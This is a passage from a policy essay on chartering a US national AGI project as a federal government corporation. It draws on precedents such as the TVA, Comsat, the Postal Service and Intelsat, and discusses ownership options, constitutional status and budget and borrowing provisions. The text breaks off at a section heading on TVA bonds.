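# Chartering a National AGI Project as a Federal Government Corporation: Benefits, Risks and Charter Provisions

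## Government corporations and the proposals for a national AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do, though definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. Since 2024 a federal commission, several think tanks and some politicians in the United States have argued that the government should build AGI itself, direct the companies trying to build it, or own part of them. The term "national AGI project" covers any effort to build AGI that the US government owns, directs or charters. The debate has mostly been about whether to have such a project and less about which legal body would run it, although the choice of body affects who owns the resulting models, who can dismiss the project's leaders, where its money comes from and who audits it.

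A federal government corporation is one possible form for a national AGI project. Congress creates these corporations by statute to sell a service and cover much of their own costs. It has done so for over a century, often in emergencies. Many of the early corporations date from the two world wars and the Depression, and a good number were abolished or absorbed into other parts of the government once the emergency had passed.

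### What a government corporation is

*Federal Government Corporations*, a 2011 overview by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, provides the working definition used here. It defines a government corporation as a federal agency that Congress establishes for a public purpose, that provides a market-oriented product or service, and that Congress intends to earn revenue roughly equal to its spending. This excludes quite a few bodies with "corporation" in their names. For example, it excludes the Millennium Challenge Corporation, which Congress called a government corporation, because it gives out foreign aid grants and was never meant to support itself. The mortgage company Fannie Mae earns revenue under a federal charter, but the Congressional Research Service classes it as a private institution.

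Other sources define government corporations differently. The Congressional Research Service counted 17 in 2011, while *Government Corporations* (1995), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, covered 22. For an AGI project, the revenue test probably matters most. A public lab that sold access to its models could plausibly meet it, but a classified programme with nothing to sell would fail both that test and the ones President Truman proposed in 1948 for when to use the form.

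A government corporation is part of the government even if it looks like a private business. The Supreme Court held in *Lebron* (1995), a case about the passenger railway Amtrak, that Congress cannot end a corporation's governmental status just by declaring it private. The Constitution therefore limits what a government corporation may do. If one sold a chatbot, it would presumably face free-speech claims from users that a private lab does not.

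The states have general incorporation laws, under which anyone who files the right papers can form a company. The federal government has no equivalent, so Congress creates each government corporation through its own charter, an act that sets the corporation's powers, board, money and duties. No two charters are quite alike, and drafters have a great deal of freedom. For instance, Congress can let a corporation sue and be sued in its own name, so that a contractor in a dispute can go to court and collect promptly instead of waiting for an appropriation. That would matter to a company leasing out billions of dollars' worth of chips. The Congressional Research Service observes that Congress also finds it politically easier to exempt corporations than ordinary agencies from general laws on public records and pay. But these laws apply to a corporation as they would to any other agency unless a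 statute exempts it.

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 (the Control Act) is the closest thing to a common set of rules for government corporations. It standardises budgets, audits, debt and banking for the corporations it lists by name. A wholly owned corporation, one the United States owns entirely, sends the President a "business-type budget" each year, which is a plan of expected income, costs and borrowing that replaces an ordinary agency's line-by-line request for appropriations. The President can revise the plan before it goes to Congress, and Congress can restrict how the corporation uses its funds, though it seldom does. The corporation's inspector general (its internal auditor and investigator), or an outside auditor the inspector general chooses, audits the accounts every year. The Treasury has a say in the terms of the corporation's public borrowing and in where it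 keeps its cash. The Control Act also bars agencies from setting up corporations unless a law specifically authorises it, so a president could not create an AGI corporation by executive order alone.

### The TVA, Comsat and the Postal Service

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and bring electric power to a poor region. It now sells electricity, mostly wholesale to local utilities, in Tennessee and parts of six neighbouring states. The federal government owns all of it. A full-time board of three ran the TVA directly until the mid-2000s. It now has a part-time board of nine, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, which picks the chief executive.

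Congress chartered the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) in 1962 because it wanted a commercial satellite system and did not want to leave it entirely to the telephone industry. Comsat sold satellite links, chiefly to telephone companies and other carriers. It was owned by private investors, including carriers. Shareholders elected twelve of its fifteen directors, and the President appointed the other three. Comsat was therefore not a government corporation under the definition above, but it is the best-known American example of Congress chartering a private company to commercialise a strategic technology.

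A 1970 act replaced the Post Office Department, a Cabinet department, with the US Postal Service (USPS). The USPS sells letter and parcel delivery and covers most of its costs from postage. The federal government owns it. The President appoints up to nine governors with the Senate's consent, and they choose the Postmaster General, who runs it. The Congressional Research Service counts the USPS as a government corporation, although the Control Act does not list it.

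### Proposals to build AGI as a national project

Many of the proposals take the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime atomic bomb programme, as their model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an influential version in "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is as much a forecast as a proposal. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He imagined something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, rather than literal nationalisation. He expected the core researchers to move to a secure site.

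In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI. It proposed doing this largely by giving the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

Two months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, set out a more detailed organisational plan in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo addressed to the President. It called for several "moonshot" programmes in parallel. The think tank reasoned that AGI is not purely a hardware contest and that the country can afford more than one attempt. The flagship programme would be a computing cluster on a military base, under a general officer and the President's AI czar, modelled on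 Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 vaccine programme. The memo also proposes something like a government corporation in a supporting role, an infrastructure bank that would lend to AGI projects, guarantee their loans and buy equity in them. One model for the bank is the Export-Import Bank, which is on the Congressional Research Service's list of government corporations. The memo leaves it to the government to clarify its position on nationalisation.

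Some critics of the Manhattan model still want a large public effort. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, argue that secret, centralised, military development would concentrate power in a few hands, feed public suspicion of AI and push China into a race that the United States might lose. They prefer a project modelled on the Apollo programme, which would be public and civilian and would aim to spread the technology through the economy as well as invent it. They estimate that either model would cost about 0.4 percent of US output a year, or $100 billion today.

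The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites projections of close to $600 billion in AI-related investment in the United States this year. An Apollo-sized budget would be about a sixth of that. Apollo and the Manhattan Project also ran on appropriations and had no paying customers, so neither offers much guidance on how a public lab might cover its own costs.

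In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal worry instead about dependence on a few dominant companies. They want the government to fund, own and run its own AI "stack" (the chain from chips to cloud computing, data, models and applications) alongside the private ones, and to regulate the private ones somewhat like public utilities. They emphasize hiring. Federal agencies have contracted out technical work for years, and Sitaraman and Pascal argue that this has left agencies paying high rates for uneven work while their own skills decline. Public staff could build systems and also tell when a vendor was overcharging. This proposal is the closest in spirit to the TVA, a public producer operating alongside private ones. But it defines public AI by who owns and operates the systems, and several legal forms would fit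 that definition.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is a project to build a platform for scientific discovery, though it is sometimes mentioned as if it were the national AGI project. The order invokes the Manhattan Project and directs the Department of Energy to build the platform from the computers, data and staff of its 17 national laboratories. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a Hamiltonian Journal essay by Benson Pham, then a student, points out that this is not a national AGI project and proposes a federally chartered National AGI Consortium to fill the gap. Private members would hold a majority on its board and match the federal money, and Congress would have to reauthorise it every five years. Pham's model is Sematech, the semiconductor consortium of the late 1980s. Fourteen chip companies together paid half of its $200 million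 annual budget, and the Defense Department paid the other half.

Pham's plan is the closest of these to a charter. It differs from a government corporation on the central point, however, because the consortium could not develop its own AGI products. It would arrange power, shared computing and safety research for companies that do. Pham wants this restriction so that the consortium does not pick commercial winners, but it also means the consortium would never have sales revenue to fund its operations.

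### Federal stakes and nationalisation in 2026

In 2026 the political debate moved from building a public lab to owning the private ones. In June, Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned fellow executives that momentum lay with those who want to nationalise the labs (Fortune, 2026). In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. President Trump has ruled out nationalisation, but when asked in a September interview why the government did not take shares in the labs, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he said he might, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5 percent stake in July. Anthropic and the administration denied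 having discussed a stake.

Voluntary stakes would raise money, but they would also give the government a reason to treat the companies leniently. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion, and notes that a shareholder with a stake that large has a financial interest in the company's growth. Federal stakes also have less oversight now than after the 2008 financial crisis, when the government last held corporate shares on a large scale. Congress then gave the rescue fund a special inspector general, an oversight panel and standing audits. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the current stakes have none of these.

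Senator Bernie Sanders would make the transfer compulsory. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would give the government half of every AI company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts, through a one-time tax paid in newly issued stock. A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares and appoint representatives to the companies' boards. Those representatives could put public safety or worker welfare ahead of profit without breaching their duties to the company. The President would have to choose commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That for-cause protection could be challenged under the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on presidential removal.

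The finances look shakier than the governance. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office promises an annual payout of 5 percent in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. On a $7 trillion fund, that would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends because the fund could not sell its shares, but he conceded that many AI companies do not yet make a profit. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

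None of these 2026 proposals would create a government corporation. Sanders's commission would manage a portfolio and sell nothing, and Trump's stakes would make the government a shareholder in labs that remained private companies. The Congressional Research Service's August survey of options for federal ownership does not mention government corporations either. A bill to charter a public AI corporation may exist, but if so it has attracted little notice.

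Chartering the project as a government corporation could have three benefits. A corporation that sold access to its models could spend the proceeds on chips and electricity without waiting for Congress to appropriate the money. Its charter could exempt it from civil service hiring and pay rules, and a public lab would need that exemption to compete with private labs for staff. A board and a business-type budget would also partly shield the project, which may take many years, from the politics of annual appropriations.

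Existing corporations have shown weaknesses in each of these. Their purposes can drift, as with the TVA, which began as a plan to develop a whole region and is now mainly a power company. Their board members can be removed, and in 2025 the President dismissed enough TVA directors to leave the board without the quorum it needs to act. Auditing has also been weak. From 1975 to 1990, the law required an audit of wholly owned corporations only every three years, and the Congressional Research Service found that Congress rarely looks closely at any corporation until there is a sign of financial or political trouble.

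## Deciding whether the corporate form fits and who should own it

### Truman's tests

In his 1948 budget message, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, President Truman said the corporate form suits government programmes that are "predominately of a commercial character". He meant programmes that produce revenue, could at least potentially support themselves, and carry out many business-type transactions with the public. He reasoned that such programmes need more flexibility than an ordinary appropriations budget allows, because their income, spending and even staff numbers tend to rise and fall with demand.

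An AGI project that sold access to its models to anyone willing to pay would do well on most of these tests. It would be commercial, would earn revenue early, and could have millions of customers. Its costs would also vary with demand, because each additional user needs more computing time. Its ability to support itself is more doubtful. Chessen and Martell put the cost of a national project at about $100 billion a year, and the corporation would have to earn about that much from customers who could also buy from private labs. Truman asked only that a programme be potentially self-sustaining, so a corporation could lose money for some years and still pass, but Congress would need a believable forecast of when the losses would end.

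A project that worked mostly in secret for the Defense Department would largely fail the tests for using the corporate form. The department would be its main customer and would pay with money appropriated by Congress, so charging for each task and booking the receipts as revenue would not make the project self-supporting. It would have almost no dealings with the public. Its sales would also be weak evidence of the quality of its work, since the department could not easily buy elsewhere.

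The tests matter for accountability as well as administration. Congress gives government corporations looser financial rules largely because their customers, rather than taxpayers in general, are supposed to provide the money. Congress seldom looks closely at these corporations, and the Congressional Research Service notes that no single committee or executive agency oversees all of them. This may be tolerable for a power company whose customers complain about their bills, but a classified AI project would get the same loose rules without customers who could complain.

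Congress has ignored Truman's tests before. The Legal Services Corporation and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting perform no commercial function and were set up to rely on annual appropriations. The Congressional Research Service says that a main reason for giving such bodies the corporate title was to insulate them from the government's central management agencies and general management laws. It is much easier to justify insulating a broadcaster from political pressure than to justify insulating a secret laboratory building what may be the most powerful technology the government owns.

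A national project would probably do both public and defence work. The law that chartered Comsat, U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (1962), offers one way to divide them. Comsat could sell satellite links to the government as it did to other customers, but the government remained free to build separate systems for its special needs, and the armed forces did so. An AGI corporation could likewise sell a general service to every agency, including the Defense Department, while classified work stayed inside the department. But the division would be less clear than it was for satellites, because a model trained for office work may also be good at planning a cyberattack.

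### The alternatives to a corporation

An ordinary department, or a special office like the one that ran the Manhattan Project, suits secret work better than a government corporation does. Congress appropriates the money, a Cabinet secretary answers for the results, and work can begin without a new charter. The main weakness is that secrecy can prevent the oversight that appropriations are supposed to bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed. Even Truman, Roosevelt's Vice President, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death.

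At a contractor-run national laboratory, the government owns the site and pays for the work, while a university or company employs the researchers, as the University of California did at Los Alamos from 1943. All but one of the 17 laboratories behind the Genesis Mission operate this way. The arrangement avoids civil service pay rules without requiring a new charter.

The Air Force has also used a non-profit company incorporated under California law, the Aerospace Corporation, to do research. Schrader (1965), in *The Communications Satellite Corporation*, described this as an attempt to escape red tape and take the profit out of certain kinds of research. Schrader, an Air Force lawyer, thought that the company, properly evaluated, was a government instrumentality anyway. Either arrangement could produce a good model, but both depend on an agency's budget and neither is designed to serve a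 mass market.

The government could also leave AGI with private labs and regulate them. It already has a great deal of control over defence contractors, though it typically owns no shares in them. According to Bostrom, it exerts this control by being their main buyer, issuing security clearances, restricting what they can share with foreigners, and placing its own employees in their facilities. It can also order companies to give its contracts priority and block foreign takeovers. A government that mainly wants access and security could get much of both this way, while investors paid for development.

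If AI capabilities advance very quickly, though, regulations that take years to draft will arrive too late. Bostrom compares this to a military campaign, which depends on commanders' judgment and cannot be run from a code of regulations. He suggests embedding officials in the company or holding regular meetings with a government task force. A public corporation would put the government closer to the project's decisions, but this would help only if its board members understood the technology.

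A corporation therefore makes most sense when the government wants to own the models and have customers pay for them. It is much harder to justify if either aim is missing.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Passing Truman's tests on paper does not guarantee that customers will pay. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after the Iranian revolution pushed up the price of oil, to help American companies make fuel from coal, oil shale and similar materials. The statute set ambitious production goals, equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The corporation mainly provided financing, offering loan and price guarantees to companies that would build the plants.

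The plan assumed that oil would stay expensive and probably become more so. Instead the price fell through the early 1980s and collapsed in 1986. Engineers could make synthetic fuel, but it could not compete with oil on price, and companies withdrew their projects. Congress abolished the corporation that same year, after it had supported only a handful of plants.

An AGI corporation could fail in the same way if it built an excellent model but private labs sold a similar one for much less. Bostrom expects that if several companies reach AGI, competition could eliminate a substantial fraction of the potential profits. That would benefit customers but hurt a public lab that had borrowed against those profits.

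The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's production goals were a poor idea because they committed it to quantities before anyone knew the price, and a statutory deadline for AGI would have a similar defect. But the corporation committed its money project by project, so most of what Congress had provided was still unspent when the market turned. That approach would be harder to copy in AI, where a single data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars, but a charter could still release money in stages.

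### Full public ownership

If the corporate form fits, Congress has to decide who owns the corporation. In the TVA model, the United States owns everything. For an AGI project, this would include the model weights, the numbers that let whoever holds them run the trained model. No outside shareholders could demand a quick return or sue when Congress changed the corporation's duties. Taxpayers would benefit if the project succeeded but would also bear any losses.

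The Postal Service is just as public, but the 1970 act made it an "independent establishment" of the executive branch, inside the branch but outside any department. General laws usually bind a government corporation unless a statute exempts it. Congress largely reversed that default for the Postal Service, so most federal laws on contracts, property, employees and budgets apply to it only where the postal statutes provide for it.

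The Postal Service's default would give an AGI lab more freedom, since the charter's drafters would not have to anticipate every procurement or personnel rule that might slow the lab down. But it is also riskier, because if the drafters forget to apply a law, the lab escapes a safeguard and may have no reason to mention it. Under the TVA's default, a forgotten exemption creates a nuisance that Congress can fix later. The TVA's default therefore seems better for a technology this dangerous.

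Congress could also share ownership with private investors. The federal government owned part of the first and second Banks of the United States, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it has tended to avoid such arrangements since a Supreme Court ruling in 1819. The corporate stakes that the Trump administration has taken or considered depart from that practice. Another option, which Congress chose in 1962, is a company with public duties but no federal shareholding.

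### Comsat's shares and board

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how federal departments disagreed in 1961 about who should own the satellite system. The Defense Department favoured a private company because a public one would need legislation, which it feared would cause delay. The State Department argued for public ownership, partly because it wanted to handle the talks with other governments itself. The Justice Department also supported public ownership because it was worried about monopoly.

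The Senate was also divided, with Robert Kerr leading the supporters of private ownership and Estes Kefauver leading those of public ownership. Schrader credits the eventual compromise to Nicholas Katzenbach, then an assistant attorney general. In an oral history interview, Comsat History's *Lee Loevinger*, Katzenbach's colleague Loevinger recalls suggesting to him that the President appoint some but not all of the directors. Loevinger believed that this did as much as anything to break the deadlock. In *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, Levin (1965) stresses that Congress rejected ownership by a single company, exclusive ownership by the telephone carriers, and any form of government ownership or operation.

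Congress reserved half of Comsat's shares for communications carriers that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had authorised to buy them. After the first issue, the carriers together could not hold more than half of the voting stock. Anyone else could buy the remaining shares, but no single outside holder could own more than 10 percent of the total, and foreigners could hold at most a fifth of the shares not held by carriers.

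Board seats followed the same division, with carriers electing six directors, the other shareholders electing six, and the President appointing three with the Senate's consent. To stop one carrier from dominating, Congress barred any carrier from voting for more than three candidates. Schrader pointed out that two large carriers could still, in principle, fill all six of the carriers' seats between them, because the 10 percent cap did not apply to carriers.

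The three presidential directors had less power than their titles suggest. Each served a three-year term and could speak and cast one vote on any matter before the board. They could decide the result if the carriers' six directors and the public's six disagreed, and Schrader thought it reasonable to assume that they would hold the balance of power. But they had no veto and no separate vote, and if the twelve shareholder directors agreed, they could outvote the President's three appointees.

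It was also unclear whom the three presidential appointees served. The Attorney General concluded that they held private offices and were not officers of the United States, even though the President had appointed them and the Senate had confirmed them. Schrader found some indication in the legislative history that they were to be fiduciaries of the corporation. They would then owe their loyalty to the company and could hardly vote against its interests at the White House's request. *Public Law 91-3*, which revised the election rules in 1969, kept the three seats on a board of fifteen.

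The government influenced Comsat mainly from outside its board. The FCC regulated its rates, approved the technical characteristics of its satellites, and had to authorise its borrowing and any share issues after the first. NASA supplied the rockets. The President supervised its relations with foreign governments, and Congress reserved the right to repeal or amend the charter at any time. The FCC used its powers in 1963, when it approved a $600,000 bank loan but restricted $500,000 of it to research and design. The company complained that the commission was doing the directors' job.

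Putting three public directors on an AGI lab's board, as on Comsat's, would look like public control but provide very little of it. To match the government's control over Comsat, Congress would also need a regulator with power over the lab's finances and technical plans, and an essential input that the lab could get only from the government. Rockets were such an input in 1962, but chips are not one today because private companies own nearly all of the advanced ones.

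The case for public ownership has also changed. In 1962, its supporters could argue that taxpayers had already financed practically everything a satellite system needed, so a private company would get an enormous subsidy. But private investors have paid for most of the recent progress in AI, so a public AGI corporation would more likely have to buy or license the technology, or develop its own. Schrader's other arguments hold up better. A public body can do useful research that a company would find unprofitable, and foreign governments may be more willing to deal with another government than with a firm.

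### When a corporation counts as government

The choice of owner also affects users' rights, because the Constitution limits a government corporation but generally not a private company. In two cases about Amtrak, the Supreme Court explained when a corporation counts as part of the government.

In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law, did so to further governmental objectives, and kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Michael Lebron had sued Amtrak under the First Amendment for rejecting his billboard display as political. Amtrak argued that it was a private company because its founding statute declared that it was not an agency of the US government, but the Court found that it met all three conditions.

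The Court accepted that the disclaimer in Amtrak's statute settled matters within Congress's control, such as whether the Administrative Procedure Act applies to the corporation or whether it has the government's immunity from lawsuits. But the Court held that the disclaimer did not settle citizens' constitutional rights, because otherwise the government could escape its constitutional obligations simply by setting up corporations.

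The 2015 case, *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads*, applied the same reasoning to the question of who may hold regulatory power. Congress had given Amtrak and a federal agency joint authority to set standards for passenger trains, including limits on delays caused by the freight railroads whose tracks Amtrak uses. The freight railroads objected that a private company cannot hold regulatory power. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was a governmental entity for this purpose too.

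In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Kennedy looked at how Amtrak worked in practice. The Secretary of Transportation held most of its stock and sat on its nine-member board with seven presidential appointees, whom the executive branch believed the President could remove at will. Congress set Amtrak's goals, required it to keep a route between Louisiana and Florida, and had given it more than $41 billion in subsidies over 43 years. Kennedy relied on the combination of these facts, so an AGI corporation that needed no subsidy would probably still count as governmental if the President chose its board and Congress set its mission.

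A TVA-style or postal-style AGI corporation would clearly be part of the government for constitutional purposes. A user whose account it closed over political opinions could bring a free-speech claim. The Fourth Amendment might limit how it searched private conversations for evidence of crime, and due process might require some kind of hearing before it cut off a person who depended on the service. How far these rights would extend is uncertain, because no court has had to apply them to a government chatbot. Ordinary safety rules, such as a refusal to help make weapons, would probably survive, but the corporation would have to be ready to defend them in court.

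A company on the Comsat model would most likely count as private under *Lebron*, because the President chose only three of Comsat's fifteen directors. Existing labs would not meet the test for a government entity either, even if the government took a large stake in them, because Congress did not create them by special law. OpenAI's users might then have no constitutional protection against the company even if the government were its second-largest shareholder. If people come to need AI for work and public life, this lack of protection is a reason to prefer full public ownership, despite the litigation that such ownership would bring.

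Congress might be tempted to let a public AGI lab write safety standards for the whole industry because the lab would have a great deal of technical expertise. In the 2015 case, the freight railroads had argued that giving a for-profit corporation regulatory authority over its own industry violates due process, and the Court sent that question back to the lower court. A charter could avoid the problem by keeping the lab and the regulator separate. Governmental status also brings in the constitutional rules on appointments and the law on when a president may remove board members.

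### Open global investment

In Bostrom's model, one or more private companies develop AGI under government regulation, people and governments everywhere can buy shares, and the host government gives strong assurances that it will not seize the business. He regards the status quo as an imperfect version of this. He offers the model as an option to compare with others and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

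In his most detailed example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", leads the field. It could issue several classes of shares. Everyone could buy a share of the profits, but shares with more votes would go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Foreign rivals could also invest, with a cap of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The US government could still block unsafe products or stop the development of more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

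Bostrom suggests ways to make the promises credible. The company could put data centres in several countries. It could even design them to run only while enough foreign governments sent periodic approval signals, so that a group of countries could shut them down if Washington broke its word. This would reassure investors, but Congress would be very unlikely to give foreign governments that power over American infrastructure.

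Part of the argument is about fairness. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He calculates that ownership of a US-owned project would have a global Gini coefficient of about 0.96, even if all Americans had equal stakes, because the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere would have nothing. He roughly estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which would make private ownership slightly more equal.

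That is a fair point against anyone who defends nationalisation as the inclusive choice for humanity, but it is less persuasive to a Congress that answers to Americans. Bostrom assumes that a public project would be perfectly equal within the United States, whereas by his figures the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the country's publicly traded shares. The calculation also equates a stake with influence, although a person with three shares in AGI Corp would have practically no influence.

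Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised another objection in the comments on the forum LessWrong, where the paper was republished. Dai, who had declined to invest in Anthropic's first round because of the risks of AI, argued that the model would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules. He added that the model would be compatible with higher taxes on very large gains, so long as they did not approach 100 percent.

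Another reader noted that the model relies on secure property rights, which China does not offer to the same degree. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version less likely but not less desirable. A third worried that the people building a superintelligence could shape it to benefit themselves at the expense of other shareholders. Bostrom accepted that insiders sometimes abuse companies, but said that officials abuse governments too and that his critics would need a reason to think companies were worse.

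His best argument is about power. When a company develops AGI under government supervision, both must agree before anything dangerous goes ahead, whereas in a Manhattan-style project the government decides alone. A wholly owned corporation was supposed to fall between the two because its board could refuse the President, but this holds only if the President cannot simply replace the board.

The promises to investors under this model would also conflict with a public charter. Congress expressly kept the right to change Comsat's charter at any time, and investors bought the shares anyway. Bostrom wants the host government to give up much of that freedom. Congress would be unwise to do so with a technology whose effects nobody can predict, even if keeping that freedom meant investors paid less for their shares.

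### Intelsat and allied ownership

Forethought also draws on Comsat's history but focuses more on Intelsat, the international organisation Comsat joined. The United States, several European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964, and it owned the global satellite system. Comsat managed it and contracted out the development work. Members invested capital, paid for what they used, and received a return and free access to the technical information.

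Votes depended on use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent at the start. New members would dilute this share, but never below 50.5 percent. The United States could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent of the votes, which meant winning over at least one European country. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members decided most things unanimously.

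Forethought's main claim is that Intelsat shows a group of countries can quickly build a commercially and strategically important technology together. The members signed their first agreements two years after the Comsat act, and the system covered every continent by 1969. They moved fast by starting with a small group and putting off the hardest questions. In return for early dominance, the United States promised to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, its vote could not exceed 40 percent, and Comsat began to hand over management.

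The study identifies several ways AGI differs from early satellite technology. AGI's military uses are more important, so the United States would be more reluctant to share it, and export controls might make sharing illegal. Governments had developed much of the early satellite technology and owned all the rockets, whereas companies lead in AI. America also depends more on its allies than it did in 1964, because it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. That gives the allies more reason to ask for a share and more bargaining power, which could slow negotiations. Forethought does not argue that an international project is desirable.

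Bostrom objects that an Intelsat for AGI would require treaties, which take time, and very large sums from governments. He also doubts that American promises to other governments are as reliable as shareholders' property rights. Under US law, Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, but the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property. He cites the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that full atomic cooperation would continue after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946. Still, he grants that the Intelsat model might seem more legitimate to other countries and could spare them US taxes on their share of the profits.

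The greatest difference from Intelsat may be the competition. The Soviet Union lagged behind in satellite communications and had little need for an international system, since most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. Its rival organisation appeared only in 1971 and stayed small. China already has capable AI companies and strong reasons to keep them. An allied AGI project might still be worth having, but it could not expect to operate without a rival for a decade, as Intelsat nearly did.

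Congress would not have to settle any of this in the charter. The 1962 act was passed when American officials had given little thought to the international arrangements, and it allowed Comsat to build and run its system alone or with foreign governments and businesses. A wholly owned AGI corporation could have the same power, which would let it start as an American project and add allies later, on terms that Congress would have a chance to approve.

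## Funding the corporation and limiting its debt

A wholly owned AGI corporation would have no outside shareholders to supply capital, so it would have to pay for chips, electricity and staff with customer revenue, loans and whatever Congress appropriated to get it started. The charter must specify how far the corporation may rely on each source. Leading AI work seems to require much more borrowing than the TVA or the Postal Service is allowed.

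### How a corporation avoids annual appropriations

An ordinary agency cannot keep what it earns. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires an official who receives money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, where it stays until Congress appropriates it. If the Department of Energy sold access to a model for $5 billion, it could not spend the money without an appropriation. A charter therefore starts by exempting the corporation from this rule and creating a fund to collect its receipts and pay its bills.

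The charter must also let the corporation spend from that fund without a new vote each year. The Constitution forbids spending public money without an appropriation made by law, but the appropriation does not have to be annual. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a permanent statute that funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's earnings. The Court held that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source for designated purposes. A charter that let the corporation spend its receipts on building and running AI systems would probably meet that test.

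Congress still receives the corporation's business-type budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, this must show income, costs, borrowing, any capital the corporation will return to the Treasury and any appropriation it needs to replace lost capital. The public administration scholar Harold Seidman described the resulting review of spending as qualitative rather than quantitative. Congress considers whether the plan makes sense but does not normally fix an amount for each item. The corporation could therefore lease more chips in April if demand for an AI service doubled in March.

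The law also requires estimates by "major activities". A charter could specify that the corporation report its computing for training new models, serving customers and safety research on separate lines. Congress could then see whether computing was growing because the corporation was training more ambitious models or because customers were using its models more.

When its receipts don't cover its costs, the corporation borrows, up to a limit set in its charter. The Postal Service borrows from the Treasury, while the TVA sells bonds to investors. Treasury loans are usually cheaper, but they put taxpayers' money directly at risk.

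### Which budget controls to keep

Several federal budget controls would still apply to the corporation unless the charter exempted it. One is apportionment, through which the White House budget office releases an agency's money in instalments, sometimes with conditions. Apportionment can apply even to money that customers pay in. A president who disliked the project could use these controls to slow the work every quarter without dismissing anyone, so the charter should exempt the corporation's receipts from apportionment.

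The corporation could also face sequestration, the automatic spending cuts that follow when Congress breaches certain budget limits. Congress exempted the TVA's power programme and the Postal Service's main fund by name. A new corporation would need its own exemption, since cutting its spending would also cut the service its customers had paid for.

Under the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, members can object to a bill that creates new borrowing authority unless the bill makes that authority depend on later appropriation acts. The sponsors of a charter would need Congress to waive this objection. Otherwise the appropriations committees would control the corporation's borrowing every year, which the corporate form is meant to avoid. Budget estimates would also tend to count money borrowed for data centres as federal spending when the corporation spent it, even if revenue from customers later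 repaid it. A large borrowing cap would therefore make the charter look expensive when Congress voted on it.

The corporation should remain subject to the Antideficiency Act, which bars officials from committing more money than they have legal authority to spend. But AI companies often reserve computing power years ahead, so the charter would have to let the corporation sign long contracts against future receipts, preferably up to a fixed total. The Government Corporation Control Act's rules on budget plans, audits and the terms of public borrowing should also continue to apply.

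These exemptions rest on the assumption that customers pay most of the corporation's bills, and a charter could make that a legal condition. For example, the exemptions could lapse after any two years in which federal agencies supplied more than half of the corporation's income. A project that came to depend on defence contracts would then return to ordinary appropriations.

### The TVA's bonds and its $30 billion cap

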